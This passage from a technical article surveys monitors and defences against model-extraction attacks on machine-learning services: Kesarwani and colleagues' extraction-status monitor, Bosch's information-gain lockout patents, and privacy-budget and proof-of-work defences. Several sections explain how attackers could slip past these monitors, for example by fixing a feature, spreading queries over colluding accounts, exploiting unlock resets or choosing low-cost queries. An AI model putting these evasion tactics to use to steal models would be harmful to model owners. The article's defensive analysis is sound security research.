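volume for leaf i = Π (maxᵢⱼ − minᵢⱼ), multiplied over all features j

The monitor adds up these volumes for all the leaves with the same label and divides by the total volume that the owner's tree assigns to that label. The result is the share of the class that the user has covered. The extraction status is the average of these shares, weighted by how common each class is in the training data:

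extraction status = Σ p_c × (share of class c covered)

Suppose the tree predicts "default" for incomes below 40,000 and "repay" for incomes from 40,000 to 100,000, at all ages from 20 to 70. A user makes two queries in the "repay" leaf, one for a 30-year-old with an income of 50,000 and one for a 60-year-old with an income of 90,000. With income in thousands and age in years, the box between them has a volume of 40 × 30 = 1,200 and the whole leaf has a volume of 60 × 50 = 3,000, so the user has covered 40% of the leaf. Two queries in the "default" leaf, one for a 30-year-old with an income of 10,000 and one for a 50-year-old with an income of 30,000, cover 20 × 20 = 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. If three-quarters of the training records were repaid loans, the status is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%.

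This strategy needs little memory, because the monitor stores only two numbers per feature for each leaf, regardless of how many queries the user makes. It also comes closer than purity gain to measuring what the user knows about the model itself, since a user who sees the leaf identifiers can be certain of the model's answer anywhere inside the boxes. To find colluding accounts, the monitor uses the same greedy method but picks the account that adds the most volume.

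The volume formula also has weaknesses. It does not apply to categorical features such as occupation, which have no width. It gives very low figures when there are many features. A user who covered 90% of a leaf's range on each of 37 features would cover only 0.9³⁷, or about 2%, of its volume. And if every query has the same value for one feature, every box has zero width in that direction and so zero volume. An attacker who guessed that the loan model ignored age could set every applicant's age to 30 and find the income cut-off exactly while the status stayed at zero.

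Three of the researchers later patented a version of this strategy for IBM, which applied in May 2018 and received the patent almost six years later. The patent, *Providing the status of model extraction in the presence of colluding users* (Kesarwani, Arya and Mehta, 2024), describes a method that compares summaries of each user's inputs with the boundaries of the model's classes and alerts the owner to users who may be extracting the model.

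### Testing the monitor on BigML

Kesarwani and colleagues tested both strategies on four decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues had trained and deployed on BigML. For the information-gain strategy, they drew the validation set at random from the training data and made it 5–10% of the size of the dataset. The last column of the table shows how many records that would be.

| Dataset | What the tree predicts | Records | Features | Classes | Validation records |
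|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Pattern | US state, from tax records | 191,283 | 37 | 51 | about 9,600–19,100 |
| GSS Survey | A person's happiness | 51,020 | 7 | 3 | about 2,600–5,100 |
| Email Importance | Whether Gmail marks an email as important | 4,709 | 14 | 2 | about 240–470 |
| Steak Survey | How a person likes steak cooked | 412 | 12 | 5 | about 21–41 |

Kesarwani and colleagues simulated two kinds of attacker. One sent random queries from across the input space and trained a decision tree on the answers. The other used path-finding, the attack Tramèr and colleagues had used to extract trees from BigML. As the attacks went on, they compared the extraction status with how often the attacker's copy agreed with the owner's model on test data.

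The copies produced by the path-finding attack improved steadily on all four datasets. The random attack's success varied because random inputs resemble the real data more closely in some datasets than in others. For the path-finding attack, the information-gain status was at first well above the accuracy of the attacker's copy, but the gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. The coverage status followed the copy's accuracy more closely for both attacks. The Steak Survey has too many categorical features for the coverage strategy, so Kesarwani and colleagues report only the information-gain results for that dataset.

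They attribute the early gap to the path-finding attack, which uses each answer only to find the rules for the current leaf, while the monitor's tree learns from all the answers at once. If so, the monitor was correctly reporting what a better attacker could have learned from the same queries. This explanation is plausible, and an owner would probably prefer an early warning to a late one. But it also makes the accuracy of the attacker's copy a poor standard for judging the status, because a gap between the two could come from either an inefficient attacker or a fault in the measure.

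The choice of validation records may have affected the results in the opposite direction. A decision tree usually divides the records it was trained on more cleanly than new ones. Since the validation records came from the training data, the owner's tree probably had a higher information gain on them than it would have had on new ones. This would have made every user's extraction status too low.

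To test collusion, Kesarwani and colleagues simulated ten accounts attacking the same model at once and measured the status of the most knowledgeable group of one, three or five. They give figures for the path-finding attack on the GSS Survey, using the coverage strategy. After 1,000 queries from each account, the status was 28% for one account, 51% for three and 69% for five. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor would have missed each account on its own but caught the most knowledgeable group of three. Five accounts made five times as many queries as one, but their status was only about two and a half times as high, presumably because they had explored many of the same regions.

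They tested collusion under the information-gain strategy only with random attacks, and they report that the status rose similarly with the number of colluding accounts. So the figures of 28%, 51% and 69% show that pooling answers increases coverage, but they are not evidence about information gain. The experiment also couldn't show whether the search can find attackers among ordinary customers, because all ten accounts were attackers.

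None of the 2017 experiments included an honest user, so they provide no false-alarm rate for any threshold. To choose a threshold, an owner would have to measure how high the status of ordinary customers rises. It could rise high, because real loan applicants resemble the validation set and the answers about them are useful for training a tree.

### A high status without any learning

The formula for information gain depends only on how the leaves of the user's tree divide the validation records, not on the labels the tree predicts. It gives higher values to fine divisions even when they have nothing to do with the classes. Kesarwani and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but its size is easy to calculate from their formula.

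A tree could also sort the same 100 loans at random into 50 leaves of two. For any loan, 50 of the other 99 had the opposite outcome, so the chance that its partner is of the other class is 50/99, or 0.505. A mixed pair has an entropy of 1 bit and a matching pair has an entropy of zero, so the expected average entropy of the leaves is 0.505 bits and the expected gain is 0.495 bits. Dividing that gain by the owner's 0.531 bits gives an extraction status of 93%, although the user has learned nothing.

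A tree that put every loan in its own leaf would do even better, because every leaf would be pure. The gain would be the full 1 bit, and the status would be 188%. Information gain has a well-known bias toward splits like this. For example, splitting customers by account number separates the classes perfectly but doesn't help predict what the next customer will do.

Random pairing is an extreme case. A tree trained on real answers splits where the answers change, so its leaves usually have some connection with the classes. It also needs at least 50 queries to have 50 leaves. But some of its splits could easily be accidental, particularly if the user has made few queries about inputs with many features, or if the owner has added random errors to the answers as a defence. The 2017 design doesn't limit the tree's depth or require a minimum number of queries in each leaf, either of which would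 reduce the problem.

The size of the validation set matters most. For large sets, the gain that a random division produces is approximately

(leaves − 1) × (classes − 1) / (2 × records × ln 2)

With 10,000 validation records, two classes and 50 leaves, this comes to 0.0035 bits, less than 1% of the owner's gain in the example. The bias was therefore probably small for the larger BigML datasets, at least while the trees had few leaves. It could have been severe for the Steak Survey, where the validation set had no more than about 41 records in five classes. In a tree with a few dozen leaves, many of those records would be alone in a leaf, where the entropy is automatically zero. The bias also matters more when the owner's model is a weak predictor. If the owner's tree had a gain of only 0.05 bits, an accidental 0.0035 bits would add 7 percentage points to every user's status.

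The monitor could correct for this by shuffling the validation records among the leaves many times, keeping each leaf the same size, and subtracting the average gain from the user's and the owner's figures. The 50 random pairs would then have an expected status of zero, while the original user's status would fall only from 22% to 21%.

The monitor could also group the validation records by the label that the user's tree predicts, instead of by leaf. If the tree labelled half of the 50 random leaves "repay" and the other half "default", the records would form two groups with nearly equal numbers of repaid loans and defaults. The expected gain would be 0.007 bits, which gives a status of about 1%. The original user would keep a status of 22%, because that user's tree has only one leaf for each label.

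The status can be too low as well as too high. Suppose the owner's tree has four leaves, with 25 repaid loans and no defaults in the first, 20 and 5 in the second, 5 and 20 in the third, and no repaid loans and 25 defaults in the fourth. It predicts "repay" in the first two and "default" in the others. A user who sees only labels could copy these predictions perfectly with a two-leaf tree. The owner's tree has a gain of 0.639 bits and the copy has 0.531, so the status of a perfect copy is 83%, which would never trigger an alarm set at 90%.

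This happens because the formula uses the loans' true outcomes, but the attacker is trying to copy the owner's predictions. The monitor could instead compute the entropies from the labels that the owner's model assigns to the validation records. A perfect copy would then have a status of 100%, the maximum. The monitor would still need to group by predicted label, since the 50 random pairs would otherwise have a status of about 50%.

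There is a good reason to use information gain instead of measuring how often the user's tree agrees with the owner's model, provided that the monitor corrects for accidental divisions. Agreement is simpler, and Kesarwani and colleagues already calculated it in their experiments, but it is misleading when one class is rare. If a model predicts that 99% of applicants will repay, a tree that always predicts "repay" agrees with it 99% of the time, but it hasn't learned to recognise any defaults and its information gain is zero.

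### Extending the monitor to neural networks

In 2017 Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks to future work. They planned to look for proxy models that the monitor could train to estimate extraction, whatever type of model the owner used. The abstract of the 2018 version reports results for neural networks as well as decision trees, and for both strategies.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, state that the monitor applies only to decision trees and cannot be extended to neural networks. This conflicts with the 2018 abstract, which is better evidence of what Kesarwani and colleagues tested. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, argue more narrowly that the monitor relies too heavily on a decision tree as its proxy, which is unsuitable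 when the owner's model is very complex. They developed their own measure of extraction status for all types of model and used it to decide how much noise to add to the answers.

Their criticism is clearest for images. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the features of a photograph are individual pixels. If a user has extracted a good image classifier, a tree trained on the same answers may still perform badly, so the monitor would report a low status. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack of this kind. The attacker needs no images related to the task and queries the model with up to 30,000 public photographs chosen by active learning. The copies were neural networks, and on average they agreed with the original image classifiers 4.7 times as often as copies trained on random noise.

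A monitor could train a neural network for each user instead of a tree. A network has no leaves, so the original formula doesn't apply, but the version that groups records by predicted label works for any classifier. The main obstacle is probably the amount of computation. Even the greedy search for five colluders among ten accounts would require training 40 networks, and the monitor would have to repeat the search as new queries arrived.

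Pal and colleagues' own monitor, VarDetect, compares a user's 100 most recent queries with the owner's training data instead of estimating what the user has learned. It raises an alarm if the two sets of images look too different. The researchers simulated honest users with ordinary test images and with images from classes missing from the model's training data. They simulated attackers with random noise, altered versions of real images, and unrelated photographs. Across three image datasets, VarDetect let both kinds of honest user through and caught all three kinds of attacker with a threshold of 0.5 on its measure of difference. But because the measure depends only on the inputs, it would give the same result whether the model returned a single label or a confidence score with 16 digits.

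## What would an information-gain module do in a deployed system?

Bosch, the German engineering company, has applied for patents on a design in which a classifier flags suspicious inputs and an "information-gain module" then estimates how much the user has learned from the model's answers. Once that estimate passes a threshold, a blocker locks out the user or locks the whole system. *Robert Bosch Engineering and Business Solutions Private Limited*, a listing from the patent database IPQwery, names Robert Bosch GmbH and an Indian subsidiary as applicants. Manojkumar Parmar is an inventor on all the listed designs that protect models from copying.

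A patent application describes an invention that the applicant wants the sole right to use. It doesn't have to report any tests, and its publication doesn't mean a patent office has accepted it.

### From "wrong" inputs to a trained classifier

The earliest design, *A Method to Prevent Capturing of Models in an Artificial Intelligence Based System* (2022), dates from an Indian filing of 24 June 2019. Its abstract doesn't mention information gain. The system checks whether an input belongs to any of the classes in its data and, if not, returns "Don't Know". An attacker who sent random noise to an image classifier would then learn little about how it distinguishes cats from dogs.

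A 2022 application with the same title, dated four days later, uses information gain. Its system sorts inputs into "right" and "wrong". When an input is wrong, the system computes the gain the user has extracted and locks if that gain exceeds a preset threshold. The abstract doesn't explain what makes an input wrong.

In later applications, a trained component, usually called the submodule, does this job. In *A Method of Training a Submodule and Preventing Capture of an AI Module* (2023), which goes back to August 2020, the submodule derives a second version of each input and examines both. Bosch has reused the title for applications that recognise attacks in several other ways. A 2022 design looks for "non-robust features", patterns that influence a model's answer but that tiny changes to the input can destroy. In each case the submodule reports the attack to the information-gain module.

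A design first filed in January 2021 compares the answers of different models, as its US version (2024) explains. The submodule runs the protected model alongside at least one other, which is trained on the same data but has, for example, a different number of layers. The system treats an input as ordinary if the models return the same class and as an attack if they disagree. The design presumably relies on models trained on the same examples agreeing about similar inputs and disagreeing about strange ones. The number of models can change with the information gain recorded so far. One suggestion for making the models differ is to start the protected model with all its weights at zero, which would prevent most neural networks from learning anything useful.

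The surrogates in BALD learn from the answers the user receives, so they disagree less as the user learns more. Bosch's models learn from the owner's data, so they disagree about an input just as much the tenth time a user sends it as the first. Their disagreement measures how unusual or difficult an input is, not how much the answer adds to the user's knowledge. Honest customers with borderline inputs will therefore also trigger the module. For example, if two loan models each misjudge 10% of real applicants and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of applicants.

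### Following one query through the system

*Method of Training a Module and Method of Preventing Capture of an AI Module* (US application 2023/0050484, 2023) gives the fullest account of the lockout. Before deployment, the owner trains the classifier on inputs labelled "good" if they have produced expected outputs in the past and "bad" if they have produced unexpected ones. Bosch assumes that bad inputs will far outnumber good ones, so the owner uses only a sample of the bad inputs to keep the two groups balanced. Otherwise the system might treat every input as bad by default.

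Suppose that a user then asks the lender's model about a 19-year-old with eleven mortgages. The system handles the query as follows:

1. The input interface passes the query to both the model and the classifier.
2. The model computes an answer, whether the input is good or bad.
3. The classifier flags the input and the user who sent it.
4. The information-gain module computes how much the user has extracted.
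5. If the gain is below the threshold, the user receives an answer. If it is above, the blocker locks the user out.
6. If several users have sent bad inputs, the module also computes their cumulative gain. When that passes a threshold, the blocker locks the entire system.

The 2024 application adds a milder response. When the submodule detects an attack but the gain is still below the threshold, the blocker may alter the answer. If the gain exceeds the threshold, the system blocks the user and notifies the owner. Altered answers can slow an attacker down, but an honest customer whose input looked suspicious might get a wrong credit decision and never find out. Bosch doesn't specify whether the module computes the gain from the original answer or the altered one. If it uses the original, a user's total will include information they never received.

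### What the applications leave undefined

The biggest omission is a formula for the gain. According to the 2023 application, the module computes the gain with "information gain methodology". The 2024 version uses the same phrase and adds only that the calculation is based on attack queries. The abstracts of the related applications don't define the gain either. If Bosch means the purity measure that Kesarwani and colleagues used, the module needs a surrogate model for each user and a set of records with known outcomes, and the applications describe neither. If Bosch means information about the model itself, someone has to decide what the attacker knew beforehand.

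Bosch gives no value for the threshold and no method for choosing one. It also doesn't make clear whether the threshold applies to a single answer or to a running total. The claims, which define what a patent would cover, refer to the gain extracted by a user, which suggests a total. But the description compares the threshold with the gain from "a single instance" of bad input. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so a threshold of 5 bits could stop a user after six answers if it applied to the total, but would never stop anyone if it applied to each answer separately.

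In another passage of the 2023 description, the blocker acts on any input or user that the classifier identifies, with no condition on information gain. On that reading, the information-gain module only passes on the classifier's result. This conflicts with the rest of the design, in which a user whose total gain is low still gets an answer.

Neither application includes test results, so the design can't be judged by its detection rate or false-alarm rate. Bosch has applied for a separate patent on testing such defences by using an optimiser to search for queries that are effective for reverse-engineering the model. The abstract of that application, in IPQwery's list, contains no results either.

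The claims and detailed descriptions of both applications are about copying a model. They don't mention membership inference.

### The classifier does the detecting

Because the module computes the gain only for flagged inputs, it can't catch an attacker whom the classifier misses. Suppose that copying a model takes 1,000 equally informative answers and the classifier flags 5% of the attacker's queries. The module then records only 5% of what the attacker learns, so an alarm set at 20% of the model never goes off, even with a better formula for the gain.

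Attackers with realistic data are the most likely to escape detection. The 2023 application describes attackers who start with random queries and then move to relevant data, which lets them extract the model more efficiently. But its explanation of how to train the classifier describes the bad inputs as random queries. A classifier trained that way could easily miss someone who asks only about plausible loan applicants.

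Screening inputs first has two advantages. A bank that scores thousands of real applicants a day adds nothing to its total as long as the classifier recognises them as ordinary, whereas the monitor built by Kesarwani and colleagues counts every query. Screening also saves computation if few inputs are suspicious. The module then decides when a user's flagged inputs justify a response, which is useful because one odd input may be a typing mistake. But a simple count of flagged inputs could also do this, and Bosch offers no evidence that information gain does it better.

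### User profiles and unlocking

Under the 2023 design, the system keeps a profile of each flagged user. It can record the types of bad input, how often and at what time of day the user sent them, the user's physical and digital location, and demographic information. The system uses the profile to judge whether someone is a habitual attacker, a one-time attacker or an incidental one. A first offence might lead to a temporary lockout and repeated offences to stricter measures. Bosch doesn't explain why demographic information would help, and using it could lead the system to treat two people differently even if they sent identical queries.

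To unlock the whole system, Bosch suggests waiting for a fixed time, requiring a fixed number of "right" inputs, or having someone override the lock manually. An attacker can easily satisfy the second condition by sending ordinary inputs.

The application doesn't specify what happens to the recorded gain after an unlock. If the system keeps the old total, the next bad input triggers another lock. If the total resets to zero, the attacker gets a new allowance and keeps everything already learned. For example, with a limit of 100 bits and a one-day lockout that resets the total, an attacker who needs 1,000 bits would have them in about ten days. The stricter measures for habitual attackers might prevent this, but only if the attacker keeps using the same account.

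### Locking out everyone

The system-wide lock is meant to counter colluding accounts, but an attacker could also trigger it deliberately to cut off every customer. The attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the model, because the classifier learns to flag random inputs. If the limit were 1,000 bits and each answer were a yes or no, the attacker would need at least a thousand queries, and probably several times as many because most random inputs yield less than a full bit. At the price Amazon charged in the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, a thousand queries cost about 11 cents.

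Locking out each user who exceeds a limit of, say, 100 bits of information gain wouldn't stop an attacker who spreads the queries over a dozen accounts and keeps each one below the limit.

A lower system-wide limit protects the model better but lets an attacker force a shutdown with fewer queries. The service also has to lock before anyone finishes copying the model, so if the classifier flags all of an attacker's queries, the attacker will always need fewer queries to shut the service down than to steal the model.

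Honest customers alone could trigger the lock. If 10,000 of them each sent one input in a month that the classifier wrongly flagged, and each answer revealed 0.1 bits, their cumulative gain would reach 1,000 bits. Bosch doesn't mention old gains expiring. Adding users' gains together also counts a discovery more than once if several users make it.

The 2019 design is even more fragile because it locks the system based on one user's information gain. That may be reasonable for a single-user device, but on a shared service any customer could lock out all the others.

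An owner might still prefer an outage to having the model stolen, particularly if it was expensive to develop and customers can wait a day. Most services, though, would be safer suspending only the accounts that contributed to the total, or withholding confidence scores until someone has investigated.

### The patent office's response

All the US applications in IPQwery's list whose abstracts name an information-gain module are still pending. Bosch received two related US patents, in July 2024 and January 2025, but their abstracts don't mention information gain. One describes a blocker that alters the answers to attack inputs, and the other describes a system that verifies signatures.

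Prosecution Insights' *A Method of Training a Submodule and Preventing Capture of an AI Module* reproduces the US patent office's final rejection of one of the pending applications, issued after Bosch amended its claims in October 2025. In this version, the submodule transposes the input (for an image, this would mean swapping its rows and columns) and compares how several models respond.

The examiner found the claims obvious in light of three earlier patent applications. Lee's covers a system that runs data through a trained model, Jimenez's covers firewalls for simple connected devices, and Parandehgheibi's covers the analysis of network traffic. The examiner did not cite Kesarwani and colleagues, although their monitor is much closer to an information-gain module than a firewall is. The examiner also objected that the claims overlapped with those of another Bosch application, which differs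 mainly in changing the input's "fidelity" instead of transposing it.

The examiner cited a passage in Lee's application about supporting decisions, and others about thresholds and scoring, to show that an information-gain module already existed. Bosch argued that the combination didn't amount to its invention. But the claim describes the module only as the recipient of the submodule's findings, which makes it hard to distinguish from any other component that scores a threat. An applicant can still reply to a final rejection, and the rejection is not a judgement on whether the invention works.

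### AIShield

Bosch also has a security product for machine-learning models called AIShield. A presentation by Bosch AIShield (2021) lists four threats to such models, including extraction and membership inference, while the patent descriptions focus on copying. Slides from Bosch AIShield (2022) include genuine users with malicious intent among those who could compromise a model despite existing security measures.

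Bosch's own claims are the main source of information about what the product does. A brochure from Bosch AIShield advertises scans for vulnerability to theft and inference, defences generated for the threats found, and intrusion detection that stops attacks in real time, in the cloud and on devices. In a press release, Bosch AIShield (2022) announced several awards from Cyber Defense Magazine, including one for "Market Leader Adversarial ML Threat Mitigation". An article in Cyber Defense Magazine dates Bosch's work on the problem to 2020, a year after the first patent filings.

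A sample report by Bosch gives the product's "Defense Model" an F1 score of 1.0, which means it caught every attack in the test and raised no false alarms. This is a vendor's claim, and its value depends on what the test contained. Random noise is easy to distinguish from ordinary inputs, but an attacker with realistic data would be much harder to detect. The report also wrongly equates an F1 score of zero with chance performance. Zero means the detector caught nothing, while guessing at random on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs would score about 0.5.

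The sample report evaluates the Defense Model as a classifier, with a table of correct and incorrect classifications. This evaluation fits the trained submodule in the patent applications better than the information-gain module. It is unclear whether AIShield computes information gain at all.

*A Method of Assessing Vulnerability of an AI Model and a Framework Thereof* (Mankodiya, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a newer Bosch application, comes closer to measuring extraction. It proposes that owners test a model by stealing it themselves. The tester sends attack inputs to the model and builds a copy from the answers. The tester then uses an explanation tool to find the features of an input that matter least to the copy, alters them, sends the new input to the original model and updates the copy with the answer. After many rounds, the tester examines how the copy responds to random inputs to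 judge how vulnerable the original is. The claims don't connect this test to a lockout, but an owner who checked the copy's accuracy after each round would learn roughly how many answers it takes to build a damaging copy, and could set the lockout threshold below that number.

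## Can a privacy budget measure what a query reveals?

The Bosch applications name an information-gain module but give no formula for it. Differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy from 2006, is one way to put a number on each query. It doesn't require the operator to guess what an attacker already knows, which was the main difficulty with measuring information gain directly. But its inventors wanted to protect the people in a dataset, while a model's owner wants to protect the model.

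### Differential privacy and ε

Take two training sets that are identical except that only one of them contains a particular patient's record. A method of answering queries is differentially private if its answers are almost equally probable with either set. Formally, for any set S of possible answers,

Pr[answer in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer in S, without the record] + δ

and the same must hold with the two training sets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can matter. With ε = 0.1, a record can change the probability of an answer by a factor of about 1.1 at most. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit at all. The other number, δ, is a small probability, such as 1 in 100,000, that the guarantee fails.

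The method has to include some randomness, so operators add noise. If a lender's model always gave the same answer to the same query, and one extra record could turn a refusal into an approval, that record would raise the probability of approval from 0 to 1, and no finite value of ε could bound the change.

Every answer causes some privacy loss, and the losses add up. Two answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 0.2, and more careful accounting gives lower totals for a long series of answers. A privacy budget is the highest total ε the owner will allow.

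### Letting many models vote

For a large neural network, it is hard to calculate how much a single training record could change an answer. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem with a method called Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). The owner divides the training data into perhaps 250 slices that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each. When a query arrives, the models vote on the answer. The system adds random noise to each class's vote count and returns the class with the highest noisy count. Since each record is in only one slice, it can change only one vote.

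One vote hardly matters when nearly all the models agree, but it can decide a tie. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, used this to calculate a cost for each query, with noise drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ. They start with the probability q that the noise makes a different class win, which is at most

½ Σ erfc( (n* − nᵢ) / 2σ )

Here n* is the number of votes for the leading class, nᵢ is the number for class i, and the sum runs over all classes except the leading one. As the lead grows, erfc falls from 1 towards 0. The privacy loss approaches zero as q does.

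Suppose 250 models vote on whether a loan applicant will repay, and σ is 10. If the vote is 240 to 10 for "repay", q is about 1 in 10⁵⁹. A record that changed one model's vote would make it 239 to 11, and nobody could notice the difference from the answer, so answering uses almost none of the privacy budget.

If the vote is 130 to 120, q is 24%. Changing one vote makes it 129 to 121 and raises q to 29%. A single record has made "default" about 1.2 times as likely, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.18, the natural logarithm of 1.2.

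Taking agreement into account lowers the total ε considerably over many queries. For 1,000 answers about photographs of house numbers, Papernot and colleagues calculated a total of about 26 without looking at the votes, and 8.19 when they included them.

### Making users pay with computation

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses this privacy cost to defend against model extraction. A user has to solve a puzzle that takes computing time before reading an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the user's total privacy cost rises above what is normal.

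Such a "proof of work" is a much older idea. According to *CAPoW* (2023), a paper on defending websites against floods of traffic, researchers first proposed it to discourage junk email. In Dziedzic and colleagues' version, the server sends the user a string of characters. The user has to add an ending that makes a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed-length number, produce a result starting with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

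To set the difficulty, the server predicts the total privacy cost an honest user would have after the same number of queries. It then makes the solving time proportional to 1.0075ˣ, where x is the difference between the user's actual total and this prediction. The server needs to store only one number per user.

The answers come from the owner's original model with no noise added, so they stay accurate, but differential privacy's guarantee doesn't apply to them. The voting models only provide a score. In the experiments, an honest user's 10,000 queries about handwritten digits had a total privacy loss of 2,576. An ε that large would be meaningless as a guarantee, since it allows probabilities to change by a factor of e²⁵⁷⁶. The total is useful only for comparing users.

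Dziedzic and colleagues tested the defence on models that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The honest user sent randomly chosen test images, which resembled the training data. The eight attacks differed mainly in the images the attacker had:

- MixMatch used realistic images. It had the model label some of them and learned from an equal number of unlabelled ones as well.
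- An active-learning attack chose the realistic images about which the copy was least certain.
- Knockoff and CopyCat sent photographs unrelated to the task.
- Jacobian started with 150 realistic images and generated altered versions of them.
- DataFree had no images and trained another network to invent them.
- Two adaptive attacks looked for images with a low privacy cost.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where the original model was 95.6% accurate.

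| User | Queries | Privacy cost | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 25,147 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| MixMatch | 8,000 | 22,378 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Jacobian | 9,000 | 25,574 | 148 s | 200 s | 30.5% |
| Knockoff | 9,000 | 29,584 | 148 s | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Knockoff | 30,000 | 98,355 | 494 s | 24 hours | 87.8% |
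| DataFree | 20 million | 71.4 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles lengthened the honest user's session by 23% on CIFAR-10, 14% on the digits and 3% on the house numbers. Knockoff took 161, 289 and 40 times as long. So the defence worked as intended against attackers who had only unrelated photographs.

These large penalties came from fairly small differences in privacy cost. On CIFAR-10, the Knockoff attacker's total after 9,000 queries was only 18% higher than the honest user's. A real customer with slightly unusual photographs might also face hours of puzzles, but the experiments included no such customer. An attacker could also probably rent a processor core for six hours for less than a dollar, which is little to pay for a valuable model.

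### Comparison with entropy

Dziedzic and colleagues also tried simpler scores, including the entropy of the model's confidence scores and one based on the gap between its two most probable classes. These measure the model's uncertainty about an input, which is not the same as what the user learns from the answer, but they distinguished the attackers at least as clearly as privacy cost did. For 10,000 queries to the digit model, Knockoff's total was 116 times the honest user's for entropy, 76 times for the gap score, and only about twice for privacy cost. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about ten for entropy and 1.2 for privacy cost. A higher ratio doesn't guarantee better detection, which also depends on how much honest users differ from each other.

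Entropy is also faster to compute than privacy cost. The house-number model took 0.25 seconds to label 64 images, with or without the entropy calculation, and 2.17 seconds when it also calculated the privacy cost. Dziedzic and colleagues prefer privacy cost because calculating it requires the training data, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict. An attacker who sees confidence scores can calculate their entropy exactly.

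### What happens when the models agree?

A user can learn a lot about a model while using very little of the privacy budget. Suppose the lender with a secret income cut-off trains 250 models on separate slices of data, and their cut-offs all fall within four adjacent values of the 1,024 possible ones. An attacker who keeps halving the range gains 6 bits from the first six answers, which leaves 16 possible cut-offs. In most cases, none of those six queries falls inside the narrow band where the models differ. All 250 models then agree on every answer, so the six queries together use almost none of the privacy budget.

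A privacy budget can also overstate what a query reveals. If an attacker keeps repeating a query on which the models split 130 to 120, the calculated privacy loss rises every time. But the served model always returns the same answer, so the attacker learns nothing from the repeats.

PATE is designed to produce a copy, and it shows that copying can use little of the privacy budget. The owner uses the noisy votes to label public data, trains a "student" model on the labels, and releases the student. Papernot and colleagues trained a student on 286 answers about handwritten digits, at an ε of 1.97. It was 98.5% accurate, compared with 99.2% for a model trained directly on the private data. They also point out that the answers that use the least of the budget are the most useful for training, since a label is more likely to be right when the models agree on it.

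The MixMatch results confirm this for an attacker. With 8,000 realistic images per dataset, its copies were 99.5% accurate on digits, 97.2% on house numbers and 91.7% on CIFAR-10, and the puzzles slowed it no more than they slowed the honest user. In another test, Dziedzic and colleagues calculated the privacy cost with a single model, using votes from the training records most similar to the input. MixMatch needed only 100 answers to make a 98.0% accurate copy of the digit model, and the puzzles increased the total time from 0.69 to 0.97 seconds.

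Even unrelated photographs can use little of the privacy budget if the attacker chooses them well. Using the same single-model calculation, Dziedzic and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew in advance how much of the budget each photograph would use and sent those that used the least. On house numbers, 25,000 queries took this attacker 254 seconds, slightly less than the honest user's 257, and the copy was 88.3% accurate. The method was much less successful on the digits and CIFAR-10, where the puzzles still took many hours. A real attacker is also unlikely to know exactly how much of the budget each photograph would use.

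The researchers think attackers may not be able to collect enough realistic images. That is plausible for a rare type of medical scan, but much less so for street photographs, or for a rival bank that has its own loan applications. *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarking models, argues more generally that defences that alter the answers usually assume attackers' queries are further from the training data than honest users' queries, but that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

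A model may also have no private records to protect. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) distinguishes data privacy, which concerns individual records, from model privacy, which concerns the function a model has learned. If a company spent millions training a model on public web pages, revealing that a page was in the training set might harm nobody, but a competitor's copy of the model could ruin the business. The votes would still produce a privacy cost for each query, but that cost would measure a risk the company doesn't care about.

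*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) replaces ε with a budget measured in mutual information. The owner trains a model on each of 128 overlapping subsets of the data, each about half of the total. One of these models, chosen secretly at random, answers all the queries. The secret is which model was chosen, which amounts to log₂ 128 = 7 bits.

For every query, the system compares the answers of all 128 models and adds just enough noise to keep the expected leak below a fixed limit. It then updates its estimate of what the user could have worked out so far, which it uses to set the noise for the next answer. Zhu and colleagues proved that the total leak never exceeds the sum of the limits, even if the user adapts each query to the previous answers.

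Zhu and colleagues set the limit at 2⁻³² per answer and had the system label 210,000 public images. Together, the answers revealed less than a ten-thousandth of a bit about the secret, and an attacker could do hardly better than guess whether a record was in the training data. But a new model trained on the more reliable labels was 91.86% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.80% for the protected models without noise. They trained it so that it could answer unlimited queries safely. A customer with a similar collection of images could probably train a similar model in the same way.

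Zhu and colleagues also bound the success rate of "model stealing" at below 1% after a million answers. But they count an attack as successful only if it identifies which of the 128 models is in use. These models agree on most photographs, and an attacker can copy what they have in common without knowing which one is answering. An attacker can therefore extract most of what makes the model valuable while using almost none of the privacy budget.

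### Noise that grows with the extraction status

Yan and colleagues took a different approach in 2020. They were responding to a weakness in defences that add the same amount of noise to every answer, which is that an attacker can repeat each query and average the noise away. One such defence, called BDPL, randomly reverses some of a yes-or-no model's answers near its decision boundary. With ε = 1, an answer there is correct 84% of the time. If an attacker asks five times and takes the majority, the result is correct about 97% of the time. (In this defence, ε describes how well the noise hides an answer, not how much the answer depends on one training record.)

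Yan and colleagues lower ε as the user extracts more. To measure extraction, they calculate how strongly each query and its answer correlate with the training data and with the user's earlier queries:

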